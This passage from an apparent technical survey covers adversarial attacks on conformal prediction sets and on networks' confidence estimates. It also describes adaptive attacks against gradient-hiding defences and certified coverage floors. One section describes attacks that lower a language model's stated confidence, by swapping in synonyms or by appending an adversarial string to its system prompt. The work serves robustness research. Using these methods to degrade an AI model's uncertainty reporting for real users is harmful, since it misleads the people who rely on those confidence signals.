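A cut-off of 0.42 allows at most two labels, because three would need a total probability of at least 1.26. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses the same argument for predictors that can change their cut-off from one input to the next. The attacker reaches the limit by dividing the probability equally among as many labels as fit. If the true label is one of them, the attack does not reduce coverage.

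An attack therefore can't enlarge the set much when the model is confident and the cut-off is strict, although a strict cut-off makes the true label easier to push out. Attacked calibration reverses this by lowering the cut-off, which fell from 0.42 to 0.05 in the earlier example. A cut-off of 0.05 would allow up to 20 labels in a problem with enough classes. Even two labels are too many for a system like Hu and Su's, which acts alone only when the set contains one label.

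The limit disappears if the predictor applies its cut-off to logits, which is how Bao and colleagues define their sets. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can raise every label above the cut-off. OPSA would not find a perturbation with this effect, because its objective uses only differences between logits, and neither would attacks based on cross-entropy or entropy. An attacker who knew the cut-off could find it by maximising the original soft set size.

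APS allows much larger sets. Suppose the output over K classes is almost uniform, with tiny differences that determine the ranking. The label at rank r then has a score of about (r − 1 + u)/K, so it enters the set if r − 1 + u ≤ qK. With 100 classes and a threshold of 0.90, this admits about 90 labels. No other output produces a larger set, because ranked probabilities add up most slowly when they are equal.

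HPS already gives smaller sets than APS on clean data. In *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (2025), a ResNet-50's sets at 80% target coverage averaged 0.98 labels with HPS and 10.88 with APS. A defender worried about size attacks might therefore prefer HPS, but would have to accept its lower coverage on hard images, which *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) confirmed in experiments.

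That paper's own score, RAPS, is a compromise that adds a penalty for each rank beyond a chosen point. With a penalty of 0.1 per rank after the second and a threshold of 0.90, an almost uniform output over 100 classes gives ten labels instead of 90. This protection depends on the threshold staying low, and Liu and colleagues still found RAPS sets almost as large as the number of classes when the calibration data were attacked.

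Results on unfamiliar images give a rough idea of how much these differences matter. Akhavan Attar and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 model, calibrated for 90% coverage, on photographs of places. APS sets averaged 6.18 labels and RAPS sets 3.70, far below what a uniform output would allow. When they modified APS to account for how unfamiliar an input is to the model, the average rose to 86.76. This modification is useful when an unfamiliar image should produce a large set, but it could also make it easier for an attacker to force one.

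*Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) analyses a score based only on a label's rank. Let k be the smallest number for which at least 90% of calibration examples have their true label among the top k. Every prediction set then contains k − 1 or k labels, whatever the input, so a size attack cannot enlarge it. But users can no longer tell from the set's size which inputs are hard, and an attacker can still remove the true label by pushing it below rank k, which OPSA's objective rewards.

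## Attacks on neural networks' confidence estimates

A conformal classifier builds its sets from the probabilities that a network gives to the labels. Researchers began attacking those probabilities, and other measures of a network's uncertainty, before most work on attacking conformal sets appeared. Many of these attacks are label-preserving, meaning that they leave the network's top prediction unchanged, so monitoring accuracy alone does not reveal them.

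### Reversing the order of confidence

In selective prediction, a network answers only when its confidence is high enough and passes other inputs to a person. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduces Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), an attack against selective prediction. It moves correctly classified inputs towards the decision boundary, which lowers the network's confidence in them, and moves misclassified inputs away from it.

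Let c(x) be the network's confidence in its predicted label. ACE takes a single gradient step:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(∇c(x)) if the prediction is correct

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇c(x)) if the prediction is wrong

If the step changes the predicted label, ACE halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, ACE returns the original image, so accuracy cannot change. The attacker needs the true label to choose the step's direction. In the black-box version, the attacker takes gradients from substitute networks and queries the target network only for its predicted label.

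In selective prediction, a network answers only the inputs on which its confidence is highest. The share of inputs it answers is usually called "coverage", but this report calls it the "answer rate", because coverage in conformal prediction is how often the prediction set contains the true label. The selective risk at a given answer rate is the error rate among the answered inputs. The usual metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is the average selective risk over all answer rates, so lower is better.

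On ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 has an error rate r of 22.3%. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, its AURC would be about r, or 0.223. If every wrong prediction had higher confidence than every correct one, its AURC would be r(1 − ln r), or 0.558. The table shows ACE's results on the 50,000 validation images, with accuracy unchanged in every row.

| ℓ∞ budget | AURC, white-box | AURC, black-box |
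|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 0.0005 | 0.292 | 0.079 |
| 0.005 | 0.553 | 0.185 |
| 0.05 | – | 0.301 |

With a perturbation of 0.0005, about an eighth of a brightness level, the white-box attack made the ranking worse than random. At 0.005, it came within 1% of completely reversing the ranking, and almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The black-box attack was much stronger against a ResNet-50, with an AURC of 0.437 at 0.005, probably because the ten substitute networks were also ResNet-50s.

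More elaborate uncertainty measures did not stop the attack. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet-50s had an AURC of 0.155 at a budget of 0.0005, compared with 0.269 for a single network, but the difference was much smaller at a budget of 0.005 (0.523 and 0.555). Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off and measures uncertainty from the combined outputs. On MobileNetV2, attacking that measure directly raised AURC to 0.588, while attacking the ordinary softmax confidence raised it to 0.623.

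The ACE attack also raised the error rate of SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide whether to answer. One version answered 78% of CIFAR-10 images with an error rate of 0.7%. At the same answer rate, the error rate rose to 7.7% when ACE targeted that output and 8.3% when it targeted the softmax confidence. An attacker may therefore not need to know which uncertainty measure the system uses.

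### Making every prediction more or less certain

ACE needs the true label because it treats correct and wrong predictions differently. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, defined two attacks that push all inputs in the same direction and so don't need it. For an uncertainty measure U,

- an overconfidence attack minimises U(x + δ), so that users accept predictions they should have checked
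- an underconfidence attack maximises U(x + δ), so that users distrust every prediction and reviewers get more work than they can handle

They implemented only the first. One version directly minimises the variance between dropout runs or ensemble members. Another, the stabilising attack, averages their probabilities and uses PGD to raise the average for whichever label already has the highest. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, neither version reduced accuracy, and the stabilising attack generally lowered uncertainty more. An attack that first had to push the image into a wrong class was less efficient, because uncertainty rises as the image approaches the decision boundary and falls only after the image crosses it.

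Ledda and colleagues found deep ensembles the least robust method. At a budget of 8/255, the variance between ensemble members fell to about 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. This seems to contradict the ACE results, but both findings can be correct, because Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks, used much smaller budgets, and looked at the ranking of predictions rather than the size of the uncertainty measure.

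Semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, needed a different attack. Uncertainty is high along the edges of objects, and minimising the variance barely reduced it there. Ledda and colleagues instead pushed all pixels towards the most common label, usually the background. With a budget of 2/255, this lowered uncertainty across the whole image. However, the attack works by erasing objects from the segmentation, so it is not label-preserving. The evidence is also limited to two example images from the PASCAL VOC benchmark.

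Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, ran both kinds of attack under the condition that the predicted label k stays the same. Their underconfidence attack minimises the margin between the top two labels, and their overconfidence attack minimises the distance from full confidence:

underconfidence: p_k − max_{j≠k} p_j

overconfidence: 1 − p_k

They also combined the two, as ACE does, in a "maximum miscalibration attack" that lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones. The main experiments used Square Attack, a black-box method that searches by querying the model. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks, including one trained on GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

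| Attack | CIFAR-100 (88.1% accuracy): mean confidence | ECE | GTSRB (97.2% accuracy): mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | 98.0% | 0.019 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 59.1% | 0.396 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 99.8% | 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 | 59.7% | 0.419 |

The overconfidence attack did little measurable harm because these accurate networks made few wrong predictions whose confidence it could raise. Raising confidence was also harder than lowering it. For CIFAR-100 images with about 90% confidence, the attack on ResNet needed an average of 36.5 queries to raise confidence by ten points and 8.5 to lower it by the same amount.

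Detectors built for ordinary adversarial examples did worse on these attacks. On CIFAR-100, a detector that examines an image's frequency spectrum separated clean images from ordinary Square Attack images perfectly, with an AUC (area under the detection curve) of 100, where 50 is chance. Its AUC fell to 70.5 for underconfidence attacks and 52.3 for overconfidence attacks. The best detector had AUCs of 90.2 and 78.1 respectively, so the attacks were harder to detect but still detectable. The attacks' ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, which Obadinma and colleagues describe as low, allows changes of about 13 brightness levels, compared with the usual eight.

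### Images from outside the training classes

Uncertainty estimates are also supposed to warn users about out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from anything in the training data. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to suppress that warning. Their attack starts with an out-of-distribution image, for which every available label is wrong. It finds the label to which the model currently assigns the highest probability, then uses gradient steps to raise that probability.

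The experiments covered four methods: deep ensembles, DUQ, DUE and SNGP. DUQ measures the distance from an input's features to a typical point for each class. DUE and SNGP both add a Gaussian process, a statistical model with built-in uncertainty, to a neural network. Models trained on handwritten digits were tested on pictures of letters, with a budget of 0.1. Models trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN benchmark, with a budget of 0.016, or about four brightness levels. A model rejected an image if its highest probability was below 0.9.

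| Method | Letters rejected, clean | Attacked | House numbers rejected, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 43% |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 65% | 52% | 98% | 90% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |

No method was reliably robust. DUE failed almost completely on letters but kept most of its rejections on house numbers. DUQ did well at these budgets, but at a budget of 0.063 it rejected only 4% of house numbers.

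Ensembles are probably more vulnerable than these results suggest. When the budget for house numbers rose to 0.063, the plain ensemble rejected more images than it did without an attack (76%). The worst case cannot improve as the budget grows, so the attack must have missed more damaging perturbations. Zeng and colleagues attacked the ensembles with one gradient step instead of ten, and one large step can easily overshoot.

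Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, examined Dirichlet-based models. An ordinary classifier outputs one list of probabilities, whereas these models output a distribution over such lists, described by a positive number α_k for each label. The predicted probability is

p_k = α_k / (α_1 + … + α_K)

and the sum of the α values works like a count of evidence. With two labels, the values (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give 50% each, but the second pair expresses much more certainty that 50% is right. In principle, this lets a model distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one.

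The researchers tested four such models with PGD under ℓ2 budgets. They measured uncertainty by the differential entropy of the predicted distribution, which reflects how spread out it is. They then scored how well this measure separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. They attacked one group at a time, making either familiar images look unfamiliar or unfamiliar images look familiar.

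| Model | Clean | CIFAR-10 images attacked, ℓ2 0.5 | House numbers attacked, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 22.4 | 23.3 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 28.9 | 20.8 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 21.7 | 34.6 |

At larger budgets, several scores fell to 15.4 and stayed there, which suggests a completely reversed ranking.

Ordinary attacks on the predicted label also defeated these uncertainty estimates. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, PostNet's score for telling correct from wrong predictions fell from 98.7 to 7.8. Part of that drop occurs because the attack reduces the share of correct predictions, which is the score a random ranking would get. A second test avoids this problem by measuring how well uncertainty distinguishes attacked images from clean ones. With equal numbers of each, a random ranking would score 50 and a completely reversed one about 31. At a budget of 4,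 PostNet scored 31.2 and DDNet 31.4, so the models were more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones.

### Whether adversarial training helps

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argued that networks trained to resist misclassification also resist attacks on their uncertainty. For two classes, suppose an input belongs to class A with probability z. Standard training ideally leads the network to predict z. If an attacker can shift the predicted probability by β, they show that adversarial training leads it to predict

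α = z − β(2z − 1)

instead. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the prediction is 0.82. Adversarially trained networks are thus underconfident, and an overconfidence attack has further to go before it reaches a given level of certainty. An underconfidence attack has to bring the input close to the decision boundary, which these networks are trained to prevent. The first half of the argument is weaker, because a lower starting confidence doesn't limit how far the attacker can raise it. The derivation also assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium.

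The researchers defined an input's uncertainty span as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach within the budget. They measured it on 23 adversarially trained networks, using 8,000 images from each benchmark and 150 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average span ranged from 0.335 to 0.920, where the largest possible entropy is 2.30. This range excludes one network with a span of 0.149, which the researchers mark as unreliable because the network's design hides useful gradients from PGD. On ImageNet at 4/255, spans ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 out of a possible 6.91.

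These tables show how far an attacker can still shift the networks' confidence estimates, but without an undefended network for comparison, they don't show how much adversarial training helped. Robust accuracy is an imperfect guide to the size of the span. The CIFAR-10 network with the largest span had 63.9% accuracy under attack, close to that of several networks with much smaller spans. When the researchers used this network's entropy to detect CIFAR-100 images of unfamiliar classes, an overconfidence attack cut its AUC from 0.840 to 0.348, where 0.5 is chance. Under the same attack, the five other networks they tested scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

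Other studies compare adversarially trained networks with standard ones. Under the maximum miscalibration attack, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's ECE from 0.606 to 0.431 on CIFAR-100, but also cut clean accuracy from 88.1% to 79.0%. On Caltech-101, ECE fell from 0.397 to 0.079. Training on the calibration attacks themselves helped less on both datasets. Against ACE, an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 had an AURC of 0.145 at a budget of 0.0005, half that of the standard network, but did slightly worse than the standard network at 0.005. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that adversarial training brings no significant gain, which fits the result at the larger budget better than the result at the smaller one.

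Apparent robustness can be misleading in out-of-distribution detection. Kopetzki and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and proves that the majority decision holds within some radius. At one noise level, an adversarially trained PriorNet provably recognised 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images as familiar but none of the house-number images as unfamiliar. At twice that level, the figures were 0% and 100%, so at each level the model appeared robust because it treated nearly every image the same way.

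### Confidence that a language model states

Users of a language model often can't see its internal probabilities, but they can ask it to state its confidence along with its answer. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower this stated confidence while keeping the meaning of the question the same. One attack deletes each word in turn to see how much the stated confidence changes, then replaces the most influential words with synonyms or misspellings. Another uses a genetic algorithm to assemble a string of words about uncertainty and appends it to the system prompt, the instructions that precede every question, so the same string affects all later users' questions.

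The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now old models, on medical, factual and reasoning questions. The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%. They also changed the models' answers, and in the worst setting they changed every answer that had been correct. A stated confidence usually covers only the answer the model chose, while a conformal predictor needs a score for every option, so these figures don't directly show how much coverage would fall.

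### From distorted confidence to conformal sets

These studies of image attacks measured rankings, calibration errors and rejection rates, so the attacks' effects on conformal sets must be derived. The table shows label-preserving attacks on the four-class example, with the HPS cut-off of 0.42 and the APS threshold of 0.90. The true label's probability is listed first, and the last two rows are for a second image, which the network misclassifies.

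| Input | Probabilities | HPS set | APS set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clean | 0.55, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | True label | True and second labels, plus the third two times in three |
| Correct, attacked | 0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 | Empty | True, second and third labels |
| Correct, attacked to a near tie | 0.48, 0.47, 0.03, 0.02 | True and second labels | True label, plus the second 89% of the time |
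| Wrong, clean | 0.43, 0.50, 0.04, 0.03 | True and second labels | Second label, plus the true one 93% of the time |
| Wrong, attacked | 0.05, 0.92, 0.02, 0.01 | Second label | Second label 98% of the time, otherwise empty |

In the second row, the top prediction is still correct, but no label's probability reaches 0.42, so the HPS set is empty and the attack lowers coverage without lowering accuracy. Under HPS, a correct prediction can lose coverage only when the set is empty. APS keeps the true label because the label is ranked first, so its score can't exceed its probability of 0.40. The attack only makes the APS set larger.

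Misclassified inputs are more dangerous. In the last row, raising the network's confidence in its wrong answer removes the true label from both sets. The HPS set shrinks from two labels to one, so it looks more trustworthy.

A designer can prevent empty sets by always including the top label. No label-preserving attack can then remove the true label from a correctly classified input, so coverage can't fall below accuracy. This rule doesn't protect inputs that the network already misclassifies.

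Published averages show that such an attack can reduce coverage. The traffic-sign network had a mean confidence of 98.0% on clean images, 2 points short of certainty, so at most 0.020/0.28, or about 7.1%, of images can have a confidence below 0.72. Another 2.8% are misclassified. The true label must therefore have a probability of at least 0.72 on at least 90% of images, and calibrating HPS for 90% coverage on similar images would give a cut-off of about 0.72 or higher. The underconfidence attack lowered mean confidence to 59.1%, so at most 0.591/0.72, or 82%, of images can still reach that cut-off. Coverage would fall from 90% to 82% or less, while accuracy stayed at 97.2%. If the cut-off were 0.90, coverage would be at most 66%.

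The same reasoning fails for the CIFAR-100 ResNet. Its accuracy is below 90%, so 90% coverage requires a cut-off of at most 0.50. Its mean confidence under attack is 46.5%, so many true labels may remain in their prediction sets. The attack's objective is also poorly suited to removing them, because it ranks the near tie in the table (margin 0.01) above the probabilities that empty the set (margin 0.05). An attacker trying to reduce coverage would minimise the top probability instead of the margin.

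The empty sets that Gendler and colleagues' attack produced on VGG-19 are evidence that this happens in practice. But the attack was ordinary PGD, which also caused many misclassifications, so the results don't show what a purely label-preserving attack would do.

AURC and ECE can't substitute for such a measurement. AURC depends only on the order of the confidences, so ACE could change it by reversing the order of predictions between 0.50 and 0.60, without moving any of them past a cut-off of 0.42. ECE can change even when the order stays the same. The most effective defence in the calibration study stretched low confidences upwards without reordering them, and reduced ECE under attack from 0.606 to 0.218 on CIFAR-100. For a conformal predictor with a cut-off above 0.50, recalibration on the stretched values would raise the cut-off to match, so the same true labels would be missing from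 the sets.

Rejection rates convert more directly into rates of empty prediction sets, because a model that rejects an image when its highest probability is below 0.9 rejects exactly the images that would get an empty HPS set at a cut-off of 0.9. With that cut-off, the attack on SNGP would have reduced the share of house numbers with empty sets from 90% to 2%. The other 98% would each have received a single wrong label, such as "dog" or "airplane".

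## Adaptive attacks on defended predictors and the limits of measured coverage

Some networks don't provide PGD with useful gradients, including one that Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues tested. A defended conformal predictor can look robust for the same reason. If its coverage under PGD is, say, 88%, its worst-case coverage can't be higher, but PGD may have missed perturbations that would lower it to 20%.

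### Defences that hide the gradient

Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero, PGD makes no progress, and coverage stays near 90%. But an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about half the distance between two levels, so the attacker can still push most pixel values to a neighbouring level. In an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, the attacker can round when computing the network's output and ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, which gives PGD a usable direction again.

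Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, note that stronger or adaptive attacks have circumvented many heuristic defences. They cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), who warn in their title that obfuscated gradients give "a false sense of security".

Conformal scores can hide gradients too. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) replaces each score with its rank among 500 held-out scores and passes the rank through a steep sigmoid. A rank changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The paper uses this transformation to get smaller sets and proves its guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't depend on any attack failing. But running PGD directly on the transformed score would reduce coverage very little, and that would not be evidence of robustness. An attacker could follow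 the gradient of the original score instead, because the transformation never reverses the order of two scores.

Some checks can expose a failed attack. Coverage should never rise as the budget grows, and it should fall to nearly zero when the budget is unlimited. An attacker who can only send queries shouldn't lower coverage more than one who also has gradients. But passing these checks doesn't prove that the attack is close to the worst case.

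### Attacking a score averaged over noise

The defence of Gendler and colleagues needs an adaptive attack because it doesn't score the image itself. It makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise v to each, and averages the scores:

a(x, y) = average of s(x + v, y) over the noise v

s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( a(x, y) )

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and applying its inverse makes the effect of a perturbation easy to bound. The standard deviation σ of the noise sets the strength of the smoothing.

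Plain PGD follows the gradient at the image without noise, which may say little about the noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues therefore used SmoothAdv, a version of PGD that Salman and colleagues designed for smoothed classifiers in 2019. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw several noise patterns and add each one to the current image.
2. Compute the true label's probability on every noisy copy and average these probabilities.
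3. Compute the gradient of the loss, minus the logarithm of this average, with respect to the image.
4. Take a step in that direction and project the result back into the budget.

With p₁, …, p_m for the probabilities on the m copies, the gradient is

∇(−log p̄) = −(∇p₁ + … + ∇p_m) / (p₁ + … + p_m)

This points in the same direction as the gradient of the averaged HPS score. The gradient of the copies' average cross-entropy loss would not, because it divides each copy's gradient by the true label's probability on that copy. If that probability is 0.50 on one copy and 0.02 on another, this multiplies the first gradient by 2 and the second by 50. The second copy would then determine much of the attack's direction, even though the label's probability there can fall by at most 0.02.

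*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that plain PGD is weaker than this kind of attack against smoothed scores. Testing a smoothed predictor with plain PGD alone would therefore overestimate its coverage.

Gendler and colleagues combined the smoothed HPS score with an ordinary threshold calibrated on clean data for 90% coverage. They averaged the score over 256 noisy copies of each image on the CIFAR benchmarks and 64 on ImageNet. The table shows the results under SmoothAdv, along with the networks' accuracy.

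| Benchmark | ℓ2 budget | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attacked coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 75.2% | 65.2% | 86.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 50.7% | 40.8% | 87.10% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.5 | 61.0% | 53.1% | 88.12% |

Coverage fell by only two to three points, whereas the undefended predictors' coverage had fallen to between 27% and 38% at the same budgets. But smoothing doesn't account for all of this difference, because these networks had also been trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy under attack was 65.2%, compared with 26.7% for the ordinary network. Smoothing works poorly without noise training. When Gendler and colleagues applied their full defence, which also raises the threshold, to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the prediction sets contained an average of nine of the ten labels.

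Gendler and colleagues also tried a CIFAR-10 network trained on SmoothAdv attacks with the same budget and noise as in the test. Its coverage was slightly closer to the 90% target with HPS and slightly further from it with APS. Coverage did not fully reach the target even with this matched training, and they warn that a more effective attack could lower it further.

Another of their experiments tested a defence without a guarantee, proposed by Cauchois and colleagues. The method estimates from the available data how much the test data might shift, then raises the threshold accordingly. Under attack, its coverage fell short of the 90% target with a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images and with two networks trained on mild noise, but reached the target with a network trained on stronger noise. A test on only that last network would have suggested that the method protects against attacks.

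### A floor that holds for every attack

A lower bound on coverage has to come from a proof. Suppose that no perturbation within the budget can raise any label's score by more than M:

s(x + δ, y) ≤ s(x, y) + M

If the true label's clean score is at most q − M, its attacked score is at most q, so the label stays in the set whatever the attacker does. The share of inputs with such scores is a certified lower bound on coverage. Gendler and colleagues compute it from the calibration scores as the largest level whose quantile is at most q − M.

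In the running example with 19 calibration scores, the threshold is 0.58, so with M = 0.10, labels with clean scores up to 0.48 are safe. Suppose the 15th smallest calibration score is 0.47 and the 16th is 0.50. By the ranking argument behind the usual guarantee, a clean test score is no larger than the 15th calibration score with probability 15/20, so the floor is 75%. The true label from the earlier example, with a score of 0.45, is safe. A label with a score of 0.52 is not, although the attacker may not be able to raise it by the full 0.10 on that image.

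If the best known attack left this predictor with 84% coverage, the worst-case coverage would be between 75% and 84%. A better attack could lower the upper figure, and a smaller valid M could raise the lower one.

For the smoothed score s̃, Gendler and colleagues take the bound M = ε/σ from earlier work on randomized smoothing. With the CIFAR settings, M = 0.125/0.25 = 0.5, so an attack can raise the score by at most 0.5 after Φ⁻¹ is applied. An average score of 0.45 can then rise to at most 0.65. If the threshold corresponds to an average of 0.58, only labels with clean averages up to about 0.38 are guaranteed to stay in the prediction set. On all three benchmarks, the lower bound on coverage was slightly below the coverage measured under SmoothAdv. Gendler and colleagues suggest that an attack designed for the smoothed score might bring measured coverage closer to the bound.

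But Massena and colleagues found a flaw in this floor. In the worked example, the same 19 scores determine both the threshold and the 75%. Another calibration set would give a different figure, perhaps 65% or 85%, yet the theorem treats this random number as a lower bound on a single fixed probability. The proof also relies on a lemma that requires choosing the level before seeing the data. Zargarbashi and colleagues' 2024 paper on robust prediction sets contains the same error.

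The repair uses a second set of labelled examples that played no part in calibration. Massena and colleagues keep the threshold q fixed, bound the highest score an attacker could reach on each new example, and count how many bounds are at or below q. They then subtract a margin for sampling error. If 4,000 of 5,000 examples pass, the certified floor on coverage is about 77% instead of 80%, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the floor fails at the confidence level they use. The floor holds for every attack and for all budgets at once, so the defender doesn't have to choose a budget in advance.

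### Floors for Lipschitz-bounded networks

Massena and colleagues computed such floors for networks whose design limits how fast the output can change. A network is 1-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance ε moves its output by at most ε. They turn the output f_y for label y into a nonconformity score with a sigmoid:

s(x, y) = 1 − σ( (f_y(x) − b) / T )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, b shifts it and T sets its steepness. Its slope is at most 1/(4T), so M = ε/(4T). If T = 0.25, an ℓ2 budget of 0.03 can raise a score by at most 0.03. Computing this bound takes almost no time and needs no noisy copies.

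Massena and colleagues calibrated on 3,000 images and computed the coverage floors on 5,000 others, except on ImageNet, where they used 15,000 and 35,000. On CIFAR-10, the floors for Lipschitz-bounded networks were higher than those from CROWN, the same kind of program that Jeary and colleagues used. The two sets of floors came from different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the bounds. Massena and colleagues show the floors for all four image benchmarks only as curves and report no coverage under an actual test-time attack. Readers therefore can't tell how far the floors are below the level to which an attacker could reduce coverage in practice.

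In another test, Massena and colleagues used the same CIFAR-10 network throughout and built robust sets at a budget of 0.03 with two bounds, their own and a smoothing bound based on 1,024 noisy copies. Sets from their bound averaged 1.89 labels with 92.8% coverage, and the smoothing sets averaged 2.30 labels with 94.6%. They did not tune the noise level for smoothing, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Still, the difference shows that a certificate can make sets larger for reasons unrelated to how vulnerable the network is.

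### A guarantee lost in the sampling

Gendler and colleagues' full defence raises the threshold on s̃ from q to q + M, which in theory restores the 90% guarantee. Its measured coverage under SmoothAdv was slightly above 90%, so the experiments gave no sign of a problem. But Yan and colleagues found that the guarantee doesn't hold for the method as people run it. The proof assumes the exact average over all possible noise, so it doesn't account for the error when the program estimates that average from at most 256 noisy copies of the input.

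Bounding the error on every calibration example doesn't work well, because the threshold depends on all of them. If each of 10,000 estimates is within its error bound with probability 99.9%, the probability that all of them are is only about 0.0045%. Yan and colleagues avoid this by treating the estimate itself as the score. Clean estimates are exchangeable, like ordinary scores, so the threshold needs no correction. Only the test image needs error bounds, one for the clean version and one for the attacked version.

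With N noisy copies, an estimate is too low by more than b with probability at most β, and likewise too high, where

b = √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

For β = 0.001 and N = 256, b is 0.116, which is large for a score between 0 and 1. Let q be the threshold for the estimated averages before the Φ⁻¹ step. A label with an estimated average â then enters the robust set if

â − b ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ )

When q = 0.58 and ε/σ = 0.5, the robust threshold without the sampling correction would be 0.76, and a label would need an average probability of 0.24 to enter the set. The correction raises the threshold to 0.96 and lowers the required probability to 0.04. If q is above about 0.64, the corrected threshold exceeds 1 and every label enters the set.

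With the original HPS and APS scores, and at the same budgets and noise levels as before, the corrected method returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet. The rank-and-sigmoid transformation reduced the HPS sets to an average of 2.29 labels on CIFAR-10 and 26.06 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, reducing them to 59.12 also required a tighter error bound. Using more noisy copies also shrinks the sets but takes more computing time. With 4,096 copies instead of 256, the CIFAR-10 sets averaged 1.82 labels.

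### Noise that the attacker must not know

The single-sample method of Zargarbashi and colleagues avoids estimating an average. It adds one random noise pattern to each calibration image and one to each test image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction. For a given test image, let β now be the probability, over the noise, that the set contains the true label. After a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most r, this probability is still at least

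Φ( Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ )

If β averages 90% over images, the average after the attack is at least the value of this formula at β = 0.90, which is 78% when r/σ = 0.5. The actual average can be higher because β varies between images. If half of them have β = 100% and the other half 80%, the same formula gives an average of 82%.

To guarantee 90% coverage under attack, the defender calibrates for a higher level on clean images. The table shows the calculated floors and levels for σ = 0.5, and the results Zargarbashi and colleagues measured on a CIFAR-10 ResNet calibrated at the higher level.

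| ℓ2 budget | Floor when calibrated for 90% | Level needed to guarantee 90% | Measured clean coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 87.7% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 2.68 |
| 0.25 | 78.3% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 3.74 |
| 0.50 | 61.1% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 5.30 |
| 0.75 | 41.4% | 99.7% | 100% | 10.00 |

The prediction sets in the last row jump to ten labels because about 205 calibration images are too few for a level of 99.7%, which makes the threshold infinite. A larger calibration set would allow smaller prediction sets.

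These floors depend on fresh noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that an adversary can break coverage if the noise is fixed. An attacker who knows which noise pattern the predictor will add can account for it and run ordinary PGD. The perturbation then has to work for only that pattern, rather than for most of the patterns the predictor might draw. A programmer who fixes the random seed to make results reproducible could remove the protection without noticing.

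The threat model in the 2026 paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues allows the attacker to know the network, the clean image and the whole procedure, as long as the system draws new noise for every query after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. The defender therefore doesn't need to keep a seed secret forever. However, fresh noise helps an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If each set contains the true label with probability 80%, at least one of five sets will omit it 67% of the time. The coverage floor applies to a single query, so it doesn't protect a system that lets the attacker choose which answer to use.

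### The price of certainty for every input

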